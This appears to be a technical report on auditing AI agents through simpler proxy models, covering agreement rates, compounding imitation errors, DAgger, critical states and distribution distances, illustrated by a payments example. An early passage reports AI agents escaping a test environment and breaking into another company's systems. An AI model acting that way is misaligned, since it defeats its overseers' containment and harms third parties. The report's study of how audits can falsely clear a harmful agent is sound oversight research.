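# When a proxy model can stand in for an AI agent under audit

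## Auditing an agent through a simpler model

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps: it takes in a situation, acts (runs a command, sends a message, makes a payment), observes the result and acts again. Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text. An audit of an agent ends in an *audit decision* to allow, restrict or refuse the agent's use. The *agent under audit* is the system that stays in use if it passes. Auditors often examine a *proxy model*, or proxy, instead of the agent itself and apply their findings to the agent. A proxy (often called a "surrogate" in the literature) is a smaller, simpler or more accessible model that behaves much as the agent does. A finding about the proxy is useful to the auditor only if it also holds for the agent, and it is not obvious what would make it hold.

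### Why auditors use proxies

Outside auditors often cannot examine an agent directly, because they depend on the access its developer grants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they often get only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not see the model's internals. Sometimes they get even less. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions fixed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted one prototype from the incident and closed it to research.

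An auditor with poor access to a target does not always need a proxy. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out audit tasks while varying three resources: access to the target's internals, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another.

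Even with full access, an auditor may find the agent too large to analyse. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a model's parameters ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any less complicated.

Directly verifying an agent, in the strict sense of proving that a property holds for every input, is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of twenty tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the whole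 set. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. Direct verification is still possible in some cases. For example, the model checker (a program that explores every reachable state of a system) in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) works directly on a language model's choices. But it requires a memoryless model, one that acts on the current situation and ignores how it got there, and most agents in use are not memoryless.

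Running frontier models is also expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for running three of them once through standard test suites. Each model cost $715 to $935 on 500 software repairs and up to $2,270 on a suite of 517 tasks with longer runs. At the lowest repair price, $1.43 a task, observing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would cost about $143,000 on average. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) also cites cost as the reason its experiments include no large sweeps over closed frontier models.

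What auditors put in the agent's place varies a good deal:

- A decision tree reduces the agent's choices to a branching series of simple tests; Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained such trees to imitate neural networks that play simple games.
- A finite Markov chain sorts situations into a limited number of states and gives the probability that one follows another, like the chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which come from the run logs of language-model agents.
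- A distilled student is a model that learns to reproduce another model's outputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained transparent students on the scores of proprietary risk models, among them COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.
- An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can stand in for a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured when this works, because the tools that explain a network by its internal parts need exactly the access that closed models deny.
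- Another version of the same model serves when an auditor has results for one release and needs a verdict on the next.

### States, policies and trajectories

To compare an agent with a proxy, we need a way to describe what each does, usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a rule *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of landing in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. A *state* contains everything that the agent's next action may depend on. For a language-model agent, that means its whole history, including every message and tool result, so the same request at the end of two different conversations gives two different states.

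A *policy* π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent and the proxy are two policies in the same environment. An *episode* is one run of a policy from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states and actions, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain whose behaviour depends only on *P* and π, as Gross et al. (2026) explain in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*.

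How often each state comes up when a given policy runs is its *visit distribution*, *d*^π. One can build it up a step at a time. Begin with the probabilities *d*₀(*s*) of the starting states. The probability of being in *s*′ one step later is the sum, over every state and action that could lead there, of the probability of being in that state, taking that action and landing in *s*′:

*d*ₜ₊₁(*s*′) = Σₛ Σₐ *d*ₜ(*s*) · π(*a* | *s*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

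Averaging *d*ₜ over all the steps of an episode gives *d*^π, which depends on the policy. A proxy that acts even slightly differently from the agent can therefore reach states the agent seldom visits, and act differently again there. For this reason, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), a study of interacting language-model agents, treats accurate predictions on a test set as insufficient grounds for swapping a fitted model into a running system, where the model's own actions change its later inputs.

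The *harm function* *h*(*s*, *a*) is the auditor's score of how bad it is to take action *a* in state *s*. (Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, uses the same kind of function with the sign reversed.) The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future harm. Harm *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power *t* before being added to the total. With γ = 0.99, a harm one hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same harm now. With γ = 1, all steps count equally, which is fine as long as episodes end.

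### Replacing the agent or standing in for it

Suppose an auditor has shown that a proxy is safe. The operator could then replace the agent with the proxy, in which case only the proxy has to be safe and it no longer matters how well it imitated the agent. If the operator keeps the agent running instead, the proxy's safety doesn't protect anyone by itself. The proxy is then only evidence about the agent, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much the two differ.

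Rudin argues for replacing a black box with an interpretable model, at least where the stakes are high, rather than using a separate model to explain it. A separate model cannot be perfectly faithful to the black box, because if it were, it would equal the original and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. Rudin adds that replacement often loses no accuracy. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

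This position is strong for tabular data. It helps much less with an agent that reads free text, writes code and handles whatever customers send it, because nobody has a short set of rules that can do the same job. The argument from imperfect fidelity also has a gap, because it shows only that some findings about the proxy will be false of the agent. An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent makes harmful payments, for example, can use a proxy that is wrong about many other things. But it is hard to know that the proxy is right about the payments.

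Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, extends an argument that Zhou made about classifiers in 2004. Bewley holds that a proxy meant to replace an agent should be judged by how well it does the task, while one meant to interpret an agent that stays in use should be judged only by its fidelity to that agent, with no sensible compromise between the two measures. For the second purpose, a proxy that outperforms the agent is "an actively bad result", because it hides the agent's limitations. In earlier experiments by Bewley and colleagues with decision trees that imitated driving policies, medium-sized trees were around twice as effective at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest matched the original's choices on more than 99.9% of an unseen test set. A medium-sized tree would therefore suit a fleet operator who wanted a replacement,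 but it might badly mislead an auditor of the original driver.

The uses are easy to confuse, even for people who are watching for the mistake. Bewley says Bastani and colleagues confuse them, because they analysed a tree to prove things about the network behind it. But the Bastani paper seems better described as a case of replacement, since its stated goal is to learn policies that are easy to verify, and the tree is what they verify.

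### The argument behind a proxy audit

When the agent stays in use, every audit through a proxy relies, explicitly or implicitly, on an argument of the following form. Let *C* be a criterion of closeness between a proxy and an agent, and let *S* be a safety property.

1. The proxy meets criterion *C* with respect to the agent.
2. The proxy has safety property *S*.
3. Whenever a proxy meets *C* with respect to an agent, *S* carries over from the proxy to the agent.

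Therefore the agent has *S*.

The argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. Auditors establish premise 1 by comparing the two models and premise 2 by studying the proxy, which is meant to be easy to study. Neither premise is trivial to establish. The chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* come with tests of fit, and their outputs are meaningful only if the chains pass. A proof of premise 2 is only as good as the formal statement of *S*. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

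The rest of this report tests premise 3. Unlike the other premises, it is a general claim about what *C* guarantees, so no amount of data about one proxy and one agent can establish it. Making premise 3 easier to satisfy can also make premise 1 harder to check. If *C* requires the proxy and agent to act identically in every state, premise 3 is trivially true for any property of behaviour, but checking premise 1 is as hard as verifying the agent directly. If *C* is loose enough for an auditor to check on a few thousand samples, premise 3 may fail for the property being audited.

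The automaton method of Agarwal and colleagues illustrates all three premises. They approximate a language model (in their construction, a very small one with a single layer) by a weighted finite automaton, which has finitely many states and a numerical weight on each transition. A statistical test then samples the model to check whether its distribution over texts is within a tolerance ε of some such automaton. They call a pass a "certificate of abstraction" and hold that one may then reason about the model through the automaton. Closeness within ε is *C*, and whatever the auditor proves about the automaton is *S*. Premise 3 is the permission to reason from the automaton to the model, and whether it holds depends on how small ε is compared with the probability of the behaviour that worries the auditor.

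A reasonable-looking *C* can fail badly. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved this for a related problem, in which a predictive model replaces an expensive experiment in ranking candidate materials or other designs. Two such models can have the same mean squared error while one picks the best candidate and the other picks one that falls short by the largest possible margin. The difference comes from the few candidates that a model overrates most, which a search for the top candidate is likely to select even though their errors are hidden in the average. Ma and Zhao conclude that a model can be trusted only for a particular task and deployment, and that this trust no longer holds once the model is retrained.

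### The payments example

We will try each criterion on the same made-up case. An agent handles payment requests for a company, 100 per episode. Each request is independent of earlier requests and of how the agent handled them. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a special type, and the agent makes a harmful payment on every special request. The harm function scores that payment 1 and everything else 0. The auditor does not know in advance what makes a request special.

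An auditor can choose between two proxies for the agent. Proxy A acts exactly as the agent does, except that it escalates special requests to a human. Proxy B makes the same harmful payments as the agent, but on 5% of requests, all ordinary, it acts differently in a way that harms nobody and has no later effects. For example, it might file a legitimate payment under a different but equally valid account code.

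| Request | Agent | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special (1 in 100,000) | Harmful payment | Escalates to a human | Harmful payment |
| Ordinary, 5% of all requests | Harmless action | Same action | Different harmless action |
| All other ordinary requests | Harmless action | Same action | Same action |

Suppose the auditor refuses any agent that ever makes a harmful payment. Even a complete analysis of Proxy A will find no such payment, so the auditor will allow the agent. This is a *false clearance*, in which the auditor allows an agent they would have refused had they known its real behaviour. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, in which the auditor refuses or restricts an agent they would otherwise have allowed. A proxy could cause one by making harmful payments that the agent never makes. Whether either error occurs depends on the rule as well as the proxy. If the auditor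 tolerates one harmful payment in 10,000 requests, the agent qualifies, and Proxy A leads to the right decision even though it is wrong about every special request.

Proxy B is more useful than Proxy A for auditing harmful payments, because it makes every harmful payment that the agent makes, while Proxy A makes none of them. An auditor who insists on close imitation would still reject B within the first few episodes, since it differs from the agent about once in twenty requests. Someone who ran A beside the agent for thousands of requests would most likely never see them differ.

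## How often the proxy chooses the same action

The simplest way to compare a proxy with an agent is to count how often they choose the same action. Write π for the agent, π̂ for the proxy and *d* for a distribution over states. If both policies are deterministic, so that each always takes the same action in a given state, their *agreement rate* is

agreement(*d*) = Pr[π̂(*s*) = π(*s*)], with *s* drawn from *d*

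For policies that choose actions at random, one compares the action probabilities instead. An example is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The measure comes from rule extraction, a 1990s field that approximated neural networks with readable rules. Bewley traces it to a 1995 framework by Andrews and colleagues, who called it *fidelity*.

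In the payments example, with requests drawn as they arrive, the agreement rate is 99.999% for Proxy A and 95% for Proxy B. An auditor can draw a real conclusion from such a number. Suppose that harm in any one step lies between 0 and 1. Where the two policies agree, they do the same immediate harm, and where they disagree, the agent's harm exceeds the proxy's by at most 1. Averaging over the agent's own states gives

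agent's harm per step ≤ proxy's harm per step in those states + (1 − agreement rate)

For Proxy A, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.00001, so an auditor who tolerates one harmful payment in 10,000 requests can allow the agent. For Proxy B, the right-hand side is 0.00001 + 0.05, about 500 times that limit, so the auditor cannot clear the agent based on agreement alone. An auditor who tolerates no harmful payments cannot clear the agent through either proxy, because an agent that agrees with its proxy less than 100% of the time could still make one.

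### Which states count

An agreement rate can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution *d* it was measured on. On a test set of only special requests, Proxy A agrees with the agent 0% of the time and Proxy B 100%. On a set that is half special and half ordinary requests, the rates are 50% and about 97.5%.

Bewley separates three choices of *d*: the states the agent visits, the states the proxy visits, and a set of states that somebody picked because they matter. The states the agent visits are the natural default for an audit, since those are where the agent will act. In the payments example, the states the proxy visits give the same rates, because no request depends on how the agent handled earlier ones. Such independence is unusual. For example, a coding agent that deletes a file will see different error messages from one that keeps it.

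Comparing the two policies moment by moment while each runs separately is also a mistake. Once they have drifted into different situations, their outputs at the same moment are weak evidence of whether they would act alike in the same situation. Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller on this ground.

Even with *d* fixed to the agent's visits, the rate depends on how the auditor obtained the proxy. Shymanski and Sen (2026), in *SARL*, define *policy modelability* as the expected agreement between a surrogate and an agent in the agent's own states. They trained agents to cross a small grid while an adversary fitted a shallow decision tree to the agents' past moves and blocked the next move the tree predicted. During training, the tree predicted between 42% and 47% of moves on average, depending on how the agents were rewarded. After the agents had stopped exploring, with the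 adversary still refitting the tree to recent moves, it predicted between 70% and 84%. Some of that rise may come from having more data on a policy that no longer changes, but the experiment has no baseline to isolate this effect. A low rate may therefore only mean that the auditor fitted the proxy badly or too early.

### Errors that compound

An auditor who only compares choices in the agent's logged states can use the agreement rate as it is. The rate can mislead when the auditor runs the proxy through whole episodes, perhaps to estimate how often something goes wrong, because the proxy's actions then determine which states it meets. The following argument shows how misleading the rate can be over an episode of *T* steps.

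1. Start the agent and the proxy in the same state and give them the same luck in the environment. They stay in identical states until they first disagree.
2. Let εₜ be the probability that the proxy would disagree with the agent in the state the agent reaches at step *t*. The probability that they first part at step *t* is then at most εₜ.
3. After parting, the proxy may enter states unlike any in its training data, where its low error rate no longer means anything. In the worst case one policy does harm of 1 in every remaining step and the other does none. Counting step *t* itself, that makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps.
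4. The expected difference in total harm is therefore at most Σₜ εₜ(*T* − *t* + 1). This is at most *T* · Σₜ εₜ, which equals *T*²ε, where ε is the average of the εₜ.

With 100 steps per episode and an agreement rate of 99.9%, ε = 0.001. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected difference would be at most 0.1 harmful steps per episode. With such effects, the bound is 10. The difference reaches 10 when all the disagreement falls on the first step, so that the proxy errs in 10% of starting states, and each error leads to a difference in harm at all 100 steps. If the chance of a first disagreement is the same at every step, the worst case is about 4.9. The bound applies whether the proxy or the agent does more harm, so it covers the case an auditor fears, in which the agent does harm after its actions diverge from the proxy's.

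*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed this quadratic growth for policies that learn by imitation. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) extended the result to discounted problems, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces the episode length. It also showed that no better bound holds in general, using an environment where the agent makes one decision at the start and then stays in one of two states forever.

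The growth can be milder or much worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that compounding is fairly mild when actions are discrete. In continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. For discrete actions, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps *H*. If the proxy is chosen from a set of |Π| candidate policies and trained to maximise the log-probability of the agent's actions, then *n* samples of a deterministic agent reduce the gap to the order of *H* log|Π| / *n*. The bound assumes that the agent is itself one of the candidates. This is almost never true when an auditor chooses a proxy for its simplicity,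 since no small decision tree is identical to a large language model. I would therefore not rely on the linear bound in an audit.

Bewley describes a decision tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to choose the same actions as an agent playing a Mario game. When the tree played by itself, its score levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and doubling the tree's size did not raise the score.

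### Collecting the agent's choices in the proxy's states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a fix that has become standard, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). DAgger first trains the proxy on the agent's states, then runs the proxy and records the states it reaches. The agent supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states. The proxy is then retrained on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

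The error rate ε now refers to the states the proxy actually visits, so the argument no longer fails at step 3. If a single wrong action reduces total reward by at most *u*, the proxy loses at most about *uT*ε over an episode. Bastani and colleagues point out that *u* can be as large as *T* when one mistake forfeits all later reward, in which case the bound again grows quadratically with *T*.

DAgger also requires the auditor to put the agent into situations it did not reach by itself and see what it would do, which stored logs do not allow. For a language-model agent, this means feeding it a history that another model produced. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) does something similar for software repair. In each round, a small student model and its teacher together generate new episodes, and the student then trains on the teacher's choices. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy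 Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) describes how the student in such methods can drift into situations where the teacher's guidance is poor.

The agent's answers in strange situations are still its real choices, but an auditor may learn little from them about how it behaves in use if it never reaches those situations. Bewley makes a similar objection to the proofs of Bastani and colleagues, who fitted their tree to the situations the tree itself reached, which may not resemble those the network reaches.

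### Agreement through a whole episode

A stricter measure is how often the proxy and the agent agree at every step of an episode. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it to work out what an operator can learn from old logs before changing an agent, such as by installing a new model or adding a gate that refuses risky commands. They replay each logged episode with the changed agent up to the first step where it would act differently from the original.

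Let ηₜ be the probability that the two first disagree at step *t*, given that they have agreed so far. Then

whole-episode agreement = (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂) ⋯ (1 − η_T)

No factor exceeds 1, so the product cannot exceed the first factor, which is the agreement rate on the first decision, and it cannot rise as episodes get longer. An auditor can therefore reject a proxy by testing first decisions alone. If the proxy and the agent agree on only 80% of first decisions, they agree on at most 80% of whole episodes, and the auditor doesn't need to run anything further. However, high agreement on the first decision does not show that the two will agree on later ones.

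If the agent and proxy agree throughout an episode with probability *m*, the chance of any given event during an episode differs between them by at most 1 − *m*. This bound covers delayed harm, which the per-step inequality does not. For Proxy A, *m* is 0.99999 to the power 100, or about 99.9%, so the bound is about one episode in 1,000. The agent reaches that limit: in about one episode in 1,000, it makes a harmful payment where the proxy would have caused no harm. For Proxy B, *m* is only 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%, so the bound is about 99.4%, which is too loose to be useful.

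Zhao and colleagues measured the decline on 600 logged episodes of a command-line agent. They replayed a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. Agreement with the log fell from 0.77 after one step to 0.57 after forty. The possible range for the probability of harm, estimated from the log alone, widened from 0.018–0.030 to 0.043–0.473.

When the researchers replaced the model itself, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, even with the same inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced all 99 under identical conditions, but only 2 when the researchers changed the low-level code that runs it on the processor, and only 1 when they changed its numerical precision. Exact agreement over whole episodes of generated text is so strict a test that the same model can fail it after either change. An auditor of such an agent would do better to count two commands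 as the same action when they have the same effect.

Low agreement doesn't imply a difference in harm either. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which leads to harm a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. The old rule picks between them by coin toss, and the new rule always picks the action the old rule didn't. The two rules never agree, yet each leads to harm half the time.

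### Weighting states by their consequences

The choice of action hardly matters in many states but matters greatly in a few. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls these few *critical states*. A state is critical if the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. An action's value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. For example, a car with an empty road ahead can speed up or slow down slightly without consequence, but when the vehicle in front brakes hard, only one action is acceptable.

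Huang and colleagues proposed showing people a set of an agent's critical states before they decide whether to use it. In a study with 72 participants and the video game Pong, people trusted the agent much less after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state. Their trust did not fall significantly when the set lacked a state that belonged in it. That is worrying for an audit, because the set is chosen using the agent's own estimates of value and will omit any state whose importance the agent has failed to learn.

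Bastani and colleagues built consequences into the training of a proxy. Their algorithm, VIPER, is a version of DAgger that produces decision trees. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward to expect when the original agent acts from state *s* onwards. The loss for a tree π̂ in state *s* is

*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, π̂(*s*))

which is what the tree's choice costs if the original agent takes over again afterwards. VIPER draws its training states in proportion to *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*), the cost of the worst possible action, so the tree sees more of the states where a mistake would be expensive.

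Plain agreement can provably rank two proxies in the wrong order. In one example, the agent walks left along a corridor to a turning, goes down and collects a large reward. One proxy always goes left, so it matches the agent everywhere except at the turning, which it walks past, and it earns nothing. Another always goes right and disagrees with the agent in nearly every state, but it reaches a second reward almost as large as the first. As the corridor gets longer, the agreement rate approaches 100% for the proxy that earns nothing and 0% for the one that earns almost as much as the agent.

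The 2018 results were on small problems. On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that matched the neural network's perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. On cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, three nodes were enough for a perfect score. A solver then proved, under a linear approximation of the physics, that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

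In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position from which it could miss the ball. The researchers corrected the tree and proved that the new version never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others. This does not matter here because the tree replaces the network.

In more recent robotics work on weighting, *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scores a state by how much a small, deliberately chosen error in the action can raise the chance of failure. The paper estimates this by training an adversary to nudge a robot's movements within a fixed limit. Scores are high just before a grasp and low during free movement through the air.

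Training on states in proportion to this score raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. Most of the gain came from stacking cubes (68% to 91%) and hammering a nail (61% to 83%), while success at inserting a peg stayed about the same. On a real robot, success rose from 56% to 76% on one task and from 56% to 88% on another, though with only 25 trials each. Success depended heavily on how the states were weighted. In simulation, weighting by the gap between the best action and the average, as in Huang and colleagues' definition, gave 46.0%, slightly worse than no weighting, and weighting by closeness to the object gave 2.0%.

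These are gains in task performance, so they are only indirect evidence about audits. The method also searches for small errors around the right movement. An agent that either makes a payment or escalates it has no comparable small errors, so an auditor would have to consider every other available action.

### Whose reward sets the weights

All these weights come from the agent's task, but an auditor may care about something else. Suppose the developer rewarded the payments agent for each request it completed. Paying a special request completes it, so that payment would be rewarded like any other. Training a proxy with such weights might emphasize finishing requests quickly and give no extra weight to the requests that do harm.

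The best reply is to keep the method and change the reward. Let *Q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) be the total harm to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the agent, and let *V*ₕ(*s*) be the harm to expect from following the agent throughout. Bastani and colleagues prove an identity for reward whose proof works equally well for harm:

proxy's expected harm − agent's expected harm = Σₜ E[*Q*ₕ(*sₜ*, π̂(*sₜ*)) − *V*ₕ(*sₜ*)]

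The states *sₜ* are those the proxy visits. Each term is the harm that one of the proxy's choices adds or avoids, and the terms sum to the difference in harm between the two policies. If the total is negative, the agent is more harmful than the proxy, and an audit of the proxy can falsely clear the agent. Since positive and negative terms can cancel, an auditor who wants agreement in each state should sum their absolute values.

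| Measure | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate over all requests | 99.999% | 95% |
| Agreement through a whole episode | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Agreement on special requests only | 0% | 100% |
| Proxy's expected harm minus the agent's, per episode | −0.001 | 0 |

The harm-based measure ranks the two proxies correctly for an audit of harmful payments, but it is hard to compute. The auditor needs *Q*ₕ and *V*ₕ in the states where the harm occurs, and in the payments example does not know which states those are. Ordinary traffic contains one special request per 1,000 episodes on average, and until the first one arrives, an auditor who estimates the values from that traffic gets a difference of zero for both proxies.

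## How far apart the two distributions of behaviour are

Agreement rates work badly for agents that act partly at random, as most language-model agents do. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ from the first sentence onward, so even a perfect copy would often disagree with the original. But the copy would still produce each kind of run as often as the original does, so an auditor can compare the probability distributions of whole trajectories instead of comparing single actions.

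Let *p*(τ) be the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ, and *q*(τ) the probability that the proxy does. Each is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each result. The environment is the same for both, so *p* and *q* differ only because the action probabilities do.

### Total variation and yes-or-no questions

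For whole trajectories, the *total variation distance* (the largest gap in the probability of any one event) is

TV(*p*, *q*) = max_E |*p*(*E*) − *q*(*E*)| = ½ Σ_τ |*p*(τ) − *q*(τ)|

Here *E* can be any set of trajectories. Any yes-or-no question about a run, such as whether it contains a harmful payment, defines such a set, the trajectories for which the answer is yes. The probability of a yes therefore differs between agent and proxy by at most TV, even for questions the auditor didn't think to ask. If the proxy deletes a customer's records in 0.2% of episodes and TV is 0.001, the agent does so in at most 0.3%.

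The two formulas agree because the difference is largest for the set *E*\* of all trajectories that are more probable under the agent. Adding a trajectory to *E*\* or removing one cannot increase the difference. Both distributions sum to 1, so the agent's excess probability inside *E*\* equals the proxy's excess outside it, and each is half of the total absolute difference.

A similar bound holds for numerical scores. If an episode's total harm lies between 0 and *M*, the expected harm of the two policies differs by at most *M* · TV. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) also describes total variation as the smallest possible probability that two runs, one from each policy, differ, over all the ways of generating them together. The rate of disagreement over whole episodes is measured under one of these ways, with the same starting state and the same random draws,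 so it is always at least TV.

### The guessing game

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a judge sees a run of the agent or a run of the proxy, and the judge must guess which it is. The best strategy is to guess "agent" whenever the run belongs to *E*\*. The probability of guessing correctly is then

½ *p*(*E*\*) + ½ (1 − *q*(*E*\*)) = ½ (1 + TV)

Cryptographers and physicists use the same result. It appears in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012), and *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021) sketches a proof. In the payments example, the best possible judge, shown a single episode, would be right 50.05% of the time when telling the agent from Proxy A and 99.7% of the time when telling it from Proxy B.

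Real judges, whether people or trained classifiers, may be less accurate than the best possible judge, so their results give only a lower bound on the distance. A judge who is right 60% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.2. A judge who does no better than chance shows very little, because a better judge might tell the two apart. The result also depends on the rules of the test, since a judge who can choose the requests needs only one special request to expose Proxy A.

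Some methods train the proxy with such a judge. Xu and colleagues proved that if the proxy learns to match the agent's distribution of states and actions this way, the worst-case gap in expected reward grows linearly with 1/(1 − γ), rather than quadratically as it does when errors compound.

### Four other distances

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ_τ *p*(τ) log(*p*(τ) / *q*(τ))

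The KL divergence KL(*p* ‖ *q*), where *p* is the agent's distribution over runs and *q* is the proxy's, is the average over the agent's runs of the logarithm of each run's probability under the agent divided by its probability under the proxy. It is convenient when both models reveal their action probabilities, because it equals the expected sum of the divergences between their action distributions at each step of an agent's run. It is not symmetric, and the *reverse* divergence, KL(*q* ‖ *p*), averages over the proxy's runs instead.

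A small KL in either direction implies a small total variation distance, by *Pinsker's inequality*:

TV(*p*, *q*) ≤ √(KL / 2)

Because of the square root, guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.001 requires a KL of at most 0.000002. A small TV does not guarantee a small KL, since KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is infinite whenever the agent can produce a run that the proxy never produces.

If KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is finite, however large, the agent cannot do anything that is impossible for the proxy, so a proof that the proxy never makes a harmful payment also holds for the agent. But a language model typically gives every possible text some tiny probability, so when the proxy is a language model, the divergence is usually finite but nobody can prove that the proxy never makes a harmful payment.

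The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(*p*, *q*) = [Σ_τ (√*p*(τ) − √*q*(τ))²]^½

The Hellinger distance H measures the difference between the two distributions and gives a discrepancy more weight where both probabilities are small. It never exceeds √2. Since H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H, where TV is the total variation distance, an auditor who finds a small H can conclude that TV is small too. When the steps of an episode are independent, as in the payments example, the auditor can compute 1 − H²/2 for each step and multiply the results to get the value for the whole episode.

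The *Wasserstein distance* requires the auditor to choose a distance *c*(τ, τ′) between individual runs:

W(*p*, *q*) = min E[*c*(τ, τ′)]

The minimum is over all ways of drawing τ from *p* and τ′ from *q* together. W is the average distance that probability must move to turn *p* into *q*. If W is small, the two policies have nearly the same expected score, for any score that differs between two runs by no more than *c*. If *c* is the difference in harm, W bounds the difference in expected harm.

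The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a *kernel* *k*, a function that scores how similar two runs are:

MMD²(*p*, *q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are independent runs of the agent, and *y* and *y*′ are independent runs of the proxy. MMD measures how much more runs of the same model resemble each other than they resemble runs of the other model. The auditor can conclude from a small value that the two models have similar averages on the features the kernel compares. MMD can be zero for two very different models if the kernel is crude.

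*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows that total variation, Wasserstein and MMD are each the largest gap in average score between the two distributions, taken over a different set of allowed scores. Total variation allows every bounded score, Wasserstein allows only scores that change gradually between similar runs, and MMD allows only scores built from the kernel. Each distance therefore corresponds to a guessing game in which the judge may use only certain rules.

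Restricting the judge makes estimation easier. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that the usual estimates of Wasserstein and MMD converge to the true values as the sample grows, but the usual estimate of total variation does not always do so. For example, two samples of a thousand long replies will usually have no reply in common, so the estimated total variation is 1 even if both samples came from the same model.

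### The distances in the payments example

The table gives the distance between the agent and each proxy over an episode of 100 requests.

| Distance | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.994 |
| KL, in either direction | Infinite | Infinite |
| Hellinger | 0.045 | 1.41 |
| Wasserstein, where *c* counts the steps that differ | 0.001 | 5 |
| Wasserstein, where *c* is the difference in total harm | 0.001 | 0 |
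| MMD, where the only feature is whether the episode contains a harmful payment | 0.001 | 0 |

Here total variation equals the rate of disagreement over whole episodes. Like the agreement rate, it ranks the proxies in the wrong order for an audit of harmful payments, because it weights a harmless change of account code the same as a harmful payment. Proxy A's distance of 0.001 is as large as the probability of a harmful payment.

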